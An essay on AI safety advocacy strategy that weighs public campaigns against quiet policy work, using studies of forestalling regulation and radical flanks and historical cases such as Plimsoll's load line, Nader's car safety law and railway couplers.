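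The example also makes two assumptions that favour campaigners. The first is that organised groups always win, when they often lose. If they won only half the time, a law's expected value would halve, just as it does without technical agreement. The second is that the public decides as one person. In reality, each person gains a little from a safer technology and may prefer to let others campaign, so how hard it is to organise depends heavily on whether a group with members, money and staff already exists.

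### Do companies and voters behave this way?

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American industry's releases of toxic chemicals. They couldn't observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in. Members of such groups are already partly organised, so a rise in membership should make a campaign more credible. Companies did reduce their toxic releases in response to a greater threat, as measured by membership.

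This finding supports the claim that companies respond to organised people before a law compels them. It is weaker evidence that companies forestall laws this way, because a fall in pollution doesn't show that they avoided a law they would otherwise have faced. Membership is also an imperfect measure of public pressure, because places where many people join conservation groups may differ in other ways, such as having stricter local inspectors or newer factories.

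*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* leaves open whether a voluntary standard reduces the demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which suggests that collective schemes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, are better at reducing demand for regulation.

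Modest programmes weakened support for a law among activists and officials as well as voters, even though activists and officials know more about the subject and might be expected to be harder to satisfy. If campaigners secure a voluntary agreement first and push for a law later, the agreement may persuade their own supporters that a law is unnecessary. But the experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, and in a real campaign the programme's opponents would also be trying to change their minds.

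### Which promises do companies keep?

A voluntary standard protects people only if companies follow it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when facilities that had publicly committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance. Their sample covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003.

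Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to self-regulate when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, although their improvement would matter most. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

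The result on explicit threats is a problem for the campaign-first view. In the forestalling model, threats lead companies to make promises, but here the promises made under a direct threat were less reliable, perhaps because managers only wanted to avoid punishment. It may also be that managers who volunteered before anyone threatened them intended to improve anyway, and that the threatened companies already had worse problems.

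The result on surveillance supports the campaigners' case, because inspectors need legal powers and a budget, and both usually come from a legislature. Every facility in the study was already subject to a binding law, so the study can't show how companies keep their promises in an industry without one. It suggests that campaigners should ask for regular inspections of a whole industry before they ask its worst companies for promises.

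### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A campaign usually includes several groups, some more confrontational than others, and researchers have disagreed about whether the confrontational ones help. Past successes are hard to interpret because a group may turn to radical tactics when it sees a moderate rival gaining support. Its radical tactics would then appear to have caused a success that had already begun.

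*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, designed to avoid this problem. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

The first experiment used animal rights groups. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it had blocked traffic and thrown blood and entrails over meat lorries, and that some members had advocated violence against farmers. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The second experiment used climate groups. In its radical version, activists had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones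 and bottles at employees' cars.

| Average rating of the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the difference in each is small, between 0.13 and 0.14 of a standard deviation. Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, and people identified with it more. These tactics also reduced support for the radical group. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with moderate ones.

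Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Some AI campaigners hope that demanding a pause will make licensing or auditing look reasonable, but on this evidence, an extreme demand from a peaceful group may do little to help moderate groups. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to the aims they announce.

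Support for a moderate group is also different from support for its policies. Radical tactics did not change participants' answers on wider animal rights questions, such as whether they would eat less meat, and did not reduce support for climate policy. The moderate group became slightly more popular, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a law would have become more likely.

The design may also have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them easy to contrast. People who hear about the groups months apart may let their dislike of the first affect their opinion of the second. Opponents of the movement may also persuade people that the groups are the same, which is close to Leicht's fear about AI safety groups with shared donors. And because every participant read about two groups, the experiments tested whether a moderate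 group does better alongside a radical group or another moderate one, but not how it does alone.

Violence over AI has already complicated the question of what should come first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and people in AI safety condemned. It suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable when a small technical community raised the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. If so, campaigners need to consider, before they raise the alarm, whether frightened people will have a way to act politically.

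### The AI activists' case

Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan, a programme by the campaign group ControlAI to brief politicians on the risk that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard of this risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policy organisations have misunderstood their problem. They act as if politicians had considered the risk and needed persuading, so they worry about looking respectable and stay within ideas that politicians already accept.

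ControlAI first gets people's attention, by advertising to the public and sending politicians unsolicited emails, and then gives them information. Experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. But in little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 lawmakers supported its campaign on those subjects.

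These numbers are good evidence that a lawmaker can talk about extinction without ending the conversation, but weaker evidence that a law will follow. Politicians who answer an unsolicited email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are, and supporting a campaign is much less politically risky than voting against an industry or one's own party. Agreeing that regulation should be binding also doesn't settle what developers would have to do.

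*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, claims that AI safety already has enough policy ideas. Companies don't follow existing best practices, and governments don't require them to. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the American government's AI action plan mentions this, but nobody has made it mandatory. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice its competitors use would score 59%.

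Those scores only partly support the argument. Companies could gain the difference between 35% and 59% by copying one another, and political pressure might make them do it. But even a company that copied everything would miss 41% of the marks. To earn those, it would need practices that no rated company uses yet, and some of them may require the research that the post treats as less urgent.

The post's evidence about access is stronger, and it fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Industry attended 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had 10. American AI governance organisations have about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, by the post's count.

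It also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search can miss submissions that describe the same danger in other words, but probably not enough of them to make catastrophic risk a common subject. The paper attributes some of this to self-censorship. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission they prepared for another consultation, because they feared that officials would stop reading.

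Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). That number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. The post divides policymakers into four levels, from those who know that serious people are worried to those who will push for safety even when it hurts their own interests. It puts only about three members of Congress at the highest level.

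The post estimates what political will might achieve using figures from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since reduced his estimate of the difference. These are one researcher's judgements, and they concern an agreement far stronger than any that governments are negotiating. But they explain why activists think persuading politicians could be worth more than another policy paper.

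However, the post is mostly about convincing policymakers, and it does not recommend a mass movement. It says that using public attention to pressure them to act also matters. It recommends that many independent people repeatedly brief the same few hundred or thousand officials, advisers and journalists, because one meeting with a busy official will achieve very little. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation. These briefings are public advocacy by the definition used here, although much of the work happens in private meetings. The author also admits an interest in the conclusion, because the think tank does this work.

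Advocates of a public pause campaign put more weight on outside pressure. They often point to animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest against them or expose conditions on farms. A company has more reason to accept a modest improvement when refusing it would lead to protests. These advocates think AI safety has too many negotiators and too few protesters. They also say campaigners only need to tell legislators what people want a law to achieve, and can leave the drafting to others.

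In the forestalling example, this division of labour works if somebody can draft an enforceable rule. If nobody can yet, the law is worth less and the same protests produce a weaker offer. Pause advocates acknowledge that a simple demand is also politically risky, because if a divisive politician adopts it, people on the other side may reject every safety measure that sounds similar.

### The case for quieter work

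People who work inside governments think activists overestimate how much depends on the public. Much AI policy comes from ministries, regulators and international bodies, where a few officials may decide what goes into a text. These officials may not give a second meeting to a stranger with an urgent message, but if an adviser first helps them with their current work, they may call that adviser when a more serious question comes up. This kind of advising is slow and leaves little public record, so donors may not notice when it has worked.

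Inside advocates also think campaigners miss achievable improvements while demanding a moratorium. For example, a requirement to report incidents might pass now and would give regulators evidence for stronger rules later. If the next dangerous model will alarm officials as Mythos did, outside groups might be more useful preparing answers than warning them. But many officials still haven't thought seriously about engineered diseases or loss of control.

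The dispute is partly about who holds power. Briefing individual lawmakers suits Britain, where party politics and backbench pressure can force a government to act. It suits France less well, because the EU has already made the main AI law and the president's and ministers' staff handle most of what remains. American technology companies have spent heavily on inside influence, but local opposition to data centres has still changed what politicians are willing to support.

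Quiet advocates also struggle to tell whether they have any effect. If an official document repeats a think tank's recommendation, the think tank may have changed the policy, or officials may have chosen a recommendation they already found acceptable. Quiet advocates can also easily lose access to officials. The adviser who trusts them may leave after an election, and a successor who has never heard from the public about AI has little reason to return their calls.

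## What happened when campaigns ran ahead of technical agreement?

In two safety campaigns, campaigners demanded protection and other people supplied the details, roughly as some pause advocates now recommend. In Britain, Samuel Plimsoll's campaign led in 1876 to a permanent law requiring ships to carry a load line, a mark on the hull showing how deep a loaded ship may sit in the water. Nobody had agreed where the line should go, and Parliament took another fourteen years to fix its position. In the United States, Ralph Nader helped win a car safety law in September 1966, and the government issued its first standards less than five months later.

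### Plimsoll and the overloaded ships

Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Liberal MP, took up the problem of overloading from James Hall, a Newcastle merchant who was already speaking publicly against it. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, recounts that Plimsoll was looking for a cause when he met Hall in February 1870.

Plimsoll's *Our Seamen* (1873) claimed that hundreds of sailors drowned each year from easily preventable causes. Some ships were so rotten that they could finish a voyage only in fair weather, and others so heavily loaded that they would struggle in a rough sea. Sailors had little protection, because they could be imprisoned for refusing to sail once they had signed a contract. Every member of the House of Commons received a copy of the book, according to Spartacus Educational's *Merchant Shipping Act*, and in March 1873 Gladstone's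 government set up a Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships.

The Commission found Plimsoll unreliable and corrected him from official records. He had told it that the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, held only three inquiries into lost ships in 1869, when the records showed 37. But it credited him with drawing attention to deaths caused by negligent owners. Glover is harsher and compares Plimsoll to a modern populist. He relies partly on a reply to *Our Seamen* written by John Glover, a London shipowner and his great-grandfather's brother, so family loyalty may have influenced his judgment.

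### Why the Commission rejected a fixed line

Lifeboat magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* summarises the commission's preliminary report of September 1873. The commissioners accepted that overloading was dangerous but doubted that anyone could write a fair rule against it. A cargo that was safe at one time of year could be unsafe at another, and witnesses disagreed about how to calculate a limit.

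The best-known method came from Lloyd's Register, a society that surveys and classifies ships. Since 1835 it had called for three inches of freeboard, the height of the deck above the water, for every foot of depth in the hold. Two salvage associations, which worked for marine insurers, used this rule or a similar one, and the London association warned owners who loaded ships deeper than it allowed. But experienced witnesses thought a law based on the rule would be unjust and encourage builders to make light, weak ships. One witness wanted a mark that left a quarter of each ship's volume above the water. Owners of small coasting vessels said a fixed line would send them to the workhouse.

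The Commission rejected any fixed line based on the depth of the hold but left open whether another measure might work. Its final report, in July 1874, made no recommendation on the subject.

The Spectator's *The Unseaworthy Ships Commission* pointed out a weakness in this reasoning. The Indian government already regulated the freeboard and cargo weight of the ships it hired, and according to the Commission's own evidence, those ships reached India in almost perfect safety. The magazine asked why other sailors couldn't have the same protection. However, the Indian government hired about 200 ships a year and could have a surveyor judge each one. A law would have to cover more than 36,000 registered vessels, with many different officials making the decisions.

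Even supporters of a fixed line lacked a formula for setting it. Edward Reed, an MP and former chief constructor of the navy, told the Commission that the line should depend on how much of the ship's volume stayed above the water. When the commissioners asked what proportion he had in mind, he said he hadn't decided.

### The owner's load line

Plimsoll's bill for a fixed line failed by only three votes in June 1874. The new Conservative government then introduced a wider shipping bill, but withdrew it in July 1875 as the parliamentary session was ending. Plimsoll lost his temper in the House of Commons and shook his fist in the face of the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli. MPs were shocked, but the public supported him. Within days ministers introduced an emergency bill, which became law on 13 August.

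The emergency bill gave officials the power to detain unseaworthy ships. Its load line came from Charles Norwood, a shipowner and MP who had unsuccessfully sued Plimsoll over *Our Seamen*. Norwood told Parliament, according to Hansard, that he strongly objected to a fixed compulsory line and had looked for a middle course. Under his plan, each owner would choose how deeply to load his ship and mark that depth on its side. Sailors could then see the risk before they signed on, while the owner remained responsible for it.

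Reed supported this compromise. He admitted that an official line would lead to arguments over technical distinctions that MPs couldn't settle in the little time left in the session. He also thought the owner's line would have some value, because the Board of Trade would know in advance which owners planned to overload. Norwood's proposal resembles forestalling, except that the shipowner put his weaker standard into the law.

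The 1876 Act made the arrangement permanent. Officials could still detain a ship they considered overloaded, even if its owner's line was above the water. Many people ridiculed the line, and the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Samuel Plimsoll* repeats the story that some owners painted it on the funnel. Plimsoll told his constituents in 1878 that his special work was done, but in 1880 Thomas Farrer, the most senior civil servant at the Board of Trade, told a parliamentary committee that he had never liked the line and would abolish it.

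### What a freeboard table calculates

Lloyd's Register had already begun the work that eventually determined the line's position. Its chief surveyor, Benjamin Martell, drew up tables of freeboard in 1873, based on the principle Reed had described to the Commission. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* explains that a ship's reserve buoyancy is the volume above the waterline that can be made watertight. As cargo pushes the hull down, this reserve shrinks, and a ship with too little of it is more likely to take on water in rough seas.

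A freeboard table converts a required reserve into a height that an inspector can measure:

1. The surveyor measures the ship's length and depth, and works out its coefficient of fineness, which describes how full or slender the hull is. A barge has a high coefficient and a racing yacht a low one.
2. The table sets a percentage of reserve buoyancy for a ship of that size. In the tables of 1885, as Marine Review (1921) describes them, this rose from 22% for a steamer 120 feet long to 35% for one of 408 feet.
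3. The surveyor reads off the freeboard that provides this reserve, then corrects it for unusual proportions, structures on deck, the season and the route. A ship needed more freeboard for a winter crossing of the North Atlantic than for a summer voyage.

The figures below come from one page of the 1885 tables, which survives in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* on NZETC, a New Zealand online archive.

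| Depth and length of ship | Reserve buoyancy | Freeboard, slender hull (0.64) | Freeboard, medium hull (0.70) | Freeboard, full hull (0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 ft 6 in, 275 ft | 30.9% | 6 ft 1½ in | 6 ft 4 in | 6 ft 6½ in |
| 28 ft, 280 ft | 31.2% | 6 ft 4 in | 6 ft 6½ in | 6 ft 9 in |
| 28 ft 6 in, 285 ft | 31.4% | 6 ft 6 in | 6 ft 8½ in | 6 ft 11 in |
| 29 ft, 290 ft | 31.7% | 6 ft 8 in | 6 ft 11 in | 7 ft 1½ in |

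The old Lloyd's Rule would give a slender hull and a full hull of the same depth the same freeboard, but in the tables their freeboards differ by five inches or more. The tables also add more freeboard than the old rule as ships get larger. From the first row to the last, the ship's depth increases by a foot and a half. The old rule would add four and a half inches of freeboard for that increase, while the table adds seven for a medium hull. The tables therefore answered one of the Commission's main objections, that a single simple proportion would be unfair to some ships and unsafe for others.

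### From the tables to the law

Martell needed several years to extend his tables to every type of vessel. He had Lloyd's Register surveyors at various ports record how deep ships sat in the water, and he submitted the full set of tables in January 1882. Late in 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, who now ran the Board of Trade and had supported Plimsoll early on, appointed a committee of experts to settle the question. Reed chaired the committee, which included shipowners and people from the insurance business. In August 1885 they unanimously recommended tables based on Martell's, with some changes.

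The Board of Trade used the tables before any law required them. Farrer announced in its *Instructions to Surveyors* that officials would not detain a cargo ship for overloading if its owner had marked and loaded it according to the tables. Ships without such a mark would get particular attention. If a ship sank after loading too deeply, the Board would make the owner a party to the court case. Owners who accepted the voluntary standard therefore avoided the unpredictable judgement of individual officials.

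Parliament fixed the load line in 1890, with little resistance from the industry. Hansard records that the bill's supporters told the Commons they had accepted all of the shipping companies' suggestions. In the Lords, the Earl of Ravensworth warned that owners would now load to the legal limit instead of using their own judgement, and that builders would design ships to satisfy the rule at the expense of safety. He said that earlier laws on measuring tonnage had produced deep, narrow ships that were lost in heavy seas, but he didn't oppose the bill.

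### Would the tables have existed without the campaign?

Glover argues that Plimsoll deserves credit for publicizing the problem, but that other people did the hard work. He thinks we can only guess when anyone would otherwise have dealt with it.

The dates suggest that the campaign mattered more than this. Lloyd's Register had used the same simple rule since 1835, and Martell produced his first tables in the year of *Our Seamen* and the Royal Commission. The following year, Lloyd's Register began to require a load line on one new type of steamer. The minister who appointed the expert committee had once chaired a rally for Plimsoll. Insurers had wanted safer loading for decades but had not persuaded shipowners to accept a common rule.

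However, Martell might have revised the old rule even without Plimsoll's campaign. He had become chief surveyor only in 1872, and larger steamers were making the rule less suitable. Hall was also campaigning before Plimsoll. Plimsoll often asked Martell for advice, so the influence ran in both directions. The campaign probably brought the tables forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

Germany was able to move much faster once the British tables existed. In 1900 its marine association wanted some control over loading and asked owners to report how deep their ships sat on each voyage. It adopted freeboard rules in 1903, and the government approved them the next year. Marine Review describes these rules as essentially the British tables with improvements. The German rules allowed some ships to load more deeply, and Britain then relaxed its own tables.

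Plimsoll's next campaign also led quickly to a law, because a standard already existed. He wanted to stop ships from carrying loose grain, which can shift in a storm and tip a vessel over. Underwriters in New York had issued rules for stowing grain since 1860, and Canada had regulated loading at Montreal since 1873. A parliamentary committee found that most shipowners already took the necessary measures and proposed making those measures compulsory. The resulting Act passed in September 1880, about nine months after Plimsoll began campaigning. It required owners to put at least a quarter of a grain cargo in bags on the routes it covered.

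But the committee had also heard strong evidence that shifting grain was not the main cause of the losses. Ships carrying coal were sinking too, and Martell blamed designs that made ships unstable. Farrer complained that the fuss about bags had taken up his staff's time and delayed their work on those designs. Parliament acted quickly, helped by an existing standard, but it addressed the hazard that campaigners had chosen.

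### Did fewer sailors drown?

The available figures don't give a clear answer. Plimsoll's *Our Seamen* claimed that nearly 1,000 sailors a year drowned around British shores. John Glover replied that, by Plimsoll's own figures, 200 fewer people died in 1871 than in 1861, although shipping had grown.

Deaths at sea did not obviously fall after the 1876 Act. In January 1884, according to The Spectator, Chamberlain told a meeting of shipowners that one sailor in sixty had died at sea in a single year, a total of 3,500. Two months later he told the Commons that deaths had on the whole increased in recent years. A later minister gave a lower figure, one in 256, but he explained in Hansard's *Loss of life at sea* that he counted only deaths from wrecks and accidents to ships. The two figures may therefore measure different things, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the load line.

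The best evidence on overloading came from a second Royal Commission, and Lord Herschell presented it to the Lords in 1890. Investigators had examined 65 cases of missing ships and blamed overloading for 30 of the losses, or 46%. Over eight years, 944 people had died on missing ships, so the same proportion would mean about 434 deaths from overloading. According to Hansard, Herschell admitted that this estimate was not strictly accurate, and missing ships are a difficult sample because there is often no wreck to examine. Still, these ships were lost while every owner was free to choose his own load line, which suggests that the 1876 Act had not removed much of the danger.

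### Nader and the car companies

In American car safety, by contrast, much of the technical work came before the famous campaign. Researchers at Cornell University had been studying crash injuries since the early 1950s, and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) had written voluntary standards for parts such as seat belts and brakes. In 1964 Congress also ordered the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, to set safety standards for its purchases. These covered features such as padded dashboards, door latches and steering columns that gave way in a collision.

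Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash but preferred to spend money on styling and to blame drivers for accidents. In the first chapter, he claimed that the rear suspension on early Chevrolet Corvairs, made by General Motors (GM), could make drivers lose control.

GM hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and private life. The company said it wanted to know whether he was connected to lawsuits over the Corvair. When the press revealed the investigation, a Senate subcommittee that Nader had been advising called GM's president, James Roche, to explain. Roche apologised publicly on 22 March 1966. Nader later sued for invasion of privacy, and GM paid him $425,000 to settle.

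The scandal helped turn a cautious proposal into a strong law. President Johnson's original bill would have let the government decide whether to set standards, but Congress required it to. Neither chamber recorded a vote against its version of the bill, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened when specialists already had a proposal ready.

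### Borrowed standards, then a long dispute

The Act required the government to issue its first standards by 31 January 1967 and to base them on existing ones. It allowed another year for new and revised standards. All the standards had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms that let a manufacturer test a car and know whether it passed.

A new agency, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued about twenty standards by the first deadline. It took most of their content from the government's purchasing rules and the SAE. Nader thought they were too weak, with some reason, since standards borrowed from an industry seldom require much more than its better companies already do. But the standards applied to every new car from 1968, including those made by the companies that had done the least on safety.

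The agency had much more trouble when it tried to go beyond existing practice. Few Americans fastened their seat belts, so in 1969 it proposed requiring protection that worked without the passenger doing anything. The leading candidate was the airbag. Manufacturers and the agency disagreed about whether airbags would inflate reliably, how much they would cost, whether they would injure children and whether belts could protect passengers more cheaply.

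They also lacked an agreed test. In December 1972, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Chrysler that the agency could require technology the industry had not yet perfected. But the court sent the rule back because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. OSHA had lost its early grain dust cases for a similar reason.

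Politics then made the dispute longer:

- In 1974, after drivers complained about new cars that wouldn't start until they fastened their belts, Congress barred the agency from requiring such devices.
- In 1976 the Ford administration chose a voluntary trial of airbags instead of a mandate.
- In 1977 the Carter administration restored the mandate, with a start date in the 1980s.
- In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled it.
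- In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.
- In 1984 the agency issued a new rule, which manufacturers could meet with either airbags or automatic belts.

Congress finally required airbags in 1991, and the requirement covered all new cars from September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that experiences like the Chrysler case led the agency to shift its effort from standards to recalls. Judges closely examined its reasons for new standards but readily upheld orders to recall defective cars. There was little evidence, however, that recalls saved many lives. Campaigners had won a law meant to make whole fleets safer, but the agency increasingly used it to correct individual models.

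Engineering was only part of the reason for the delay. GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so the technology existed, and companies that disliked the cost had a reason to keep questioning the tests. But some of the early doubts were sound. Regulators wanted airbags to protect adults who weren't wearing belts, so the airbags had to inflate with great force. NHTSA later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them children's, to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. An earlier mandate would probably have saved far more people than it killed, but it might also have exposed more children to that danger.

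### How many lives did car standards save?

The largest estimate comes from Charles Kahane of NHTSA, who calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which were part of the first federal standards, saved about 80,000 people, and airbags about 43,000.

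Kahane counted the effect of the technologies, whoever was responsible for them. Carmakers had begun to fit front seat belts as standard before the 1966 Act, and belts saved many more lives after states began in the 1980s to fine people for not wearing them. Only part of the total is therefore due to the Act.

In a 1975 study of car safety standards, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drove less carefully once they felt safer, so any lives saved inside cars were offset, partly by more pedestrian deaths. Later work by Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence of riskier driving but concluded that the standards had still saved many lives on balance. Most researchers now accept that the benefit was large, though they disagree about its size.

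Plimsoll and Nader both won a legal duty before anyone had settled all its details. Nader's first standards came within months because engineers and government buyers had already written most of them, while Plimsoll's line had to wait for Martell's tables and an expert committee. The airbag dispute involved the same Act, agency and companies as the quick early standards, so better drafting or a stronger campaign is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference in speed. But the cases differed in cost as well as technical agreement. Airbags were far more expensive than padded dashboards, and companies might have fought them even with a perfect crash-test dummy.

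A duty that campaigners win can be weakened while the technical work is unfinished. In 1876, for example, shipowners could place the load line themselves. The American agency avoided that outcome because it had a legal deadline and could write standards without the industry's consent, but it could not protect a disputed rule from courts and changes of government. In both countries, somebody also had to keep working on the problem after the public lost interest. Martell's employer had a commercial reason to do so, because insurers and merchants relied on its judgement of ships.

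## What happened when technical agreement came before a binding rule or a public debate?

American railways, molecular biologists and offshore oil companies took the opposite route from Plimsoll and Nader by agreeing on safety measures when no national law required them. The railways' choice of a safer coupler became the basis of a federal law within six years. The biologists' precautions became a condition of government research grants, but Congress never made them law. The oil industry's standard stayed voluntary for seventeen years, until a well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers.

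### The link and the pin

In the 1880s, iron links held most American freight cars together. To couple two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together, guided the link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Many brakemen lost fingers. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, counted 369 deaths and more than 7,000 injuries from coupling in the year to June 1890.

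Henry Haines describes the search for a safer way to couple railway cars in *American Railway Management*, a collection of his speeches. He led the American Railway Association, an organisation of railway managers, and was arguing against a compulsory law, so he had reason to present the companies at their best. The Master Car Builders' Association, whose members maintained the railways' cars, did the technical work. In 1869 one member warned that couplers stood at different heights and could slide past each other, crushing the man between them. In 1871 the association set a standard height of 33 inches. In 1875 a committee decided that couplers should work automatically but found no model good enough. A group of yardmasters then said they didn't care about automatic couplers and wanted only blocks that would stop the cars from crushing them, so the car builders worked on those for several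 years.

They also had too many designs to choose from. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887. The car builders tested 42 couplers at Buffalo in 1885 and recommended 12 for further trials. Brake tests over the next two years ruled out every design with a link and pin, because these did not work on long freight trains with power brakes.

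In 1887 the association's executive committee chose the coupler that Eli Janney had patented in 1873, which works like two hands with their fingers hooked together. Members approved the choice by 474 votes to 194. The patent owners gave up their claim to the shape of the gripping surfaces, so any manufacturer could make a coupler that would lock with Janney's. The standard fixed that shape and let each manufacturer design its own mechanism. Fifty railway companies voted on the standard in October 1890, and two objected.

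The car builders reached this agreement under outside pressure. In June 1886, Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reported that New York would require an approved safety coupler on all cars built after 1 July, and that Massachusetts and Michigan already had similar laws. The car builders still preferred to wait for a better invention.

Meanwhile, a Massachusetts law had achieved little without technical agreement. After the legislature required safety couplers in 1884, the state's railroad commissioners approved several designs that wouldn't couple with one another. Railways had fitted them to only about 2,500 cars by January 1888. The commissioners later approved every coupler of the car builders' type.

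### Why one railway gained little by moving alone

A freight car often travelled over several companies' lines, in trains with other companies' cars. If a share *p* of all cars have the new coupler and trains mix cars at random, the chance that both cars at a given joint have it is *p*². The chance that only one has it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that neither has it is (1 − *p*)².

| Share of cars with the new coupler | Both cars new | One new, one old | Both cars old |
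|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 68% | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 98% | 96% | 4% | Under 1% |

Fewer than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers in 1888. In April 1892, Haines claimed that about a fifth had them. If he was right and cars were coupled at random, only 4% of joints would have been automatic. Almost a third would have joined a new coupler to an old one, which was harder than joining two old ones. These mixed joints are most common when half the cars have changed, and Haines expected casualties from them to fall rapidly after that point.

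If a railway with 5% of the country's cars converted them all while the others waited, its cars would meet a matching coupler at only one joint in twenty, assuming trains were made up at random. The railway would pay the whole cost of the conversion, and its brakemen would still handle links and pins. Real trains weren't made up at random, so a company that kept its cars on its own lines could do better, but most freight had to travel beyond them.

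Haines put the cost of converting the whole fleet at more than $25 million, or about $25 a car. Injuries cost the companies much less. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the economic historian Mark Aldrich, describes surveys from about 1900 in which only half of fatally injured workers or their families received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

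Railroads rarely exchanged passenger cars, and they changed the couplers on these much sooner than on freight cars. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted Janney's coupler for its passenger cars in 1876 but kept links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars. Interchange may not be the only reason for the difference. ASME, the engineers' society that wrote the national boiler code, points out that passengers disliked the jerk of a starting train, while managers thought employees should take care of themselves.

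### Coffin's campaign and the 1893 Act

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher, began campaigning after he saw a brakeman crush his hand between two railroad cars. He wrote newspaper articles about the accidents and spoke to churches, railway unions and the Master Car Builders. In 1883 he joined Iowa's railroad commission, and in 1890 the state passed a safety law he had sought. He then lobbied Congress and President Benjamin Harrison.

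Campaigning and technical work overlapped. Matthias Forney, an engineer who edited a trade weekly, campaigned against coupling injuries in the 1870s and, as a member of the Master Car Builders, asked the group in 1873 to appoint a committee on the problem. Aldrich describes a small group of regulators, workers and managers who pressed for better equipment in the 1880s. He thinks the ICC's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, helped them.

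Haines told railway managers in April 1892 that a law was unnecessary because the industry had already agreed. He expected companies that had changed their couplers to soon refuse cars from those that hadn't, as they already did with passenger cars. He also feared that Congress would choose the wrong coupler. Some bills would have let railway workers vote on the design, and in a New England poll 1,239 of 1,948 workers had preferred an improved link-and-pin coupler that couldn't work with power brakes. But he admitted that many companies couldn't afford to convert their cars immediately, and he gave no date for finishing the change.

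Perhaps a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers when President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. The act required cars in interstate traffic, from January 1898, to couple "automatically by impact" and to uncouple without anyone going between them. Each violation would cost a railway $100. If a car that violated the act injured a worker, he could still bring a claim even if he had knowingly accepted the danger.

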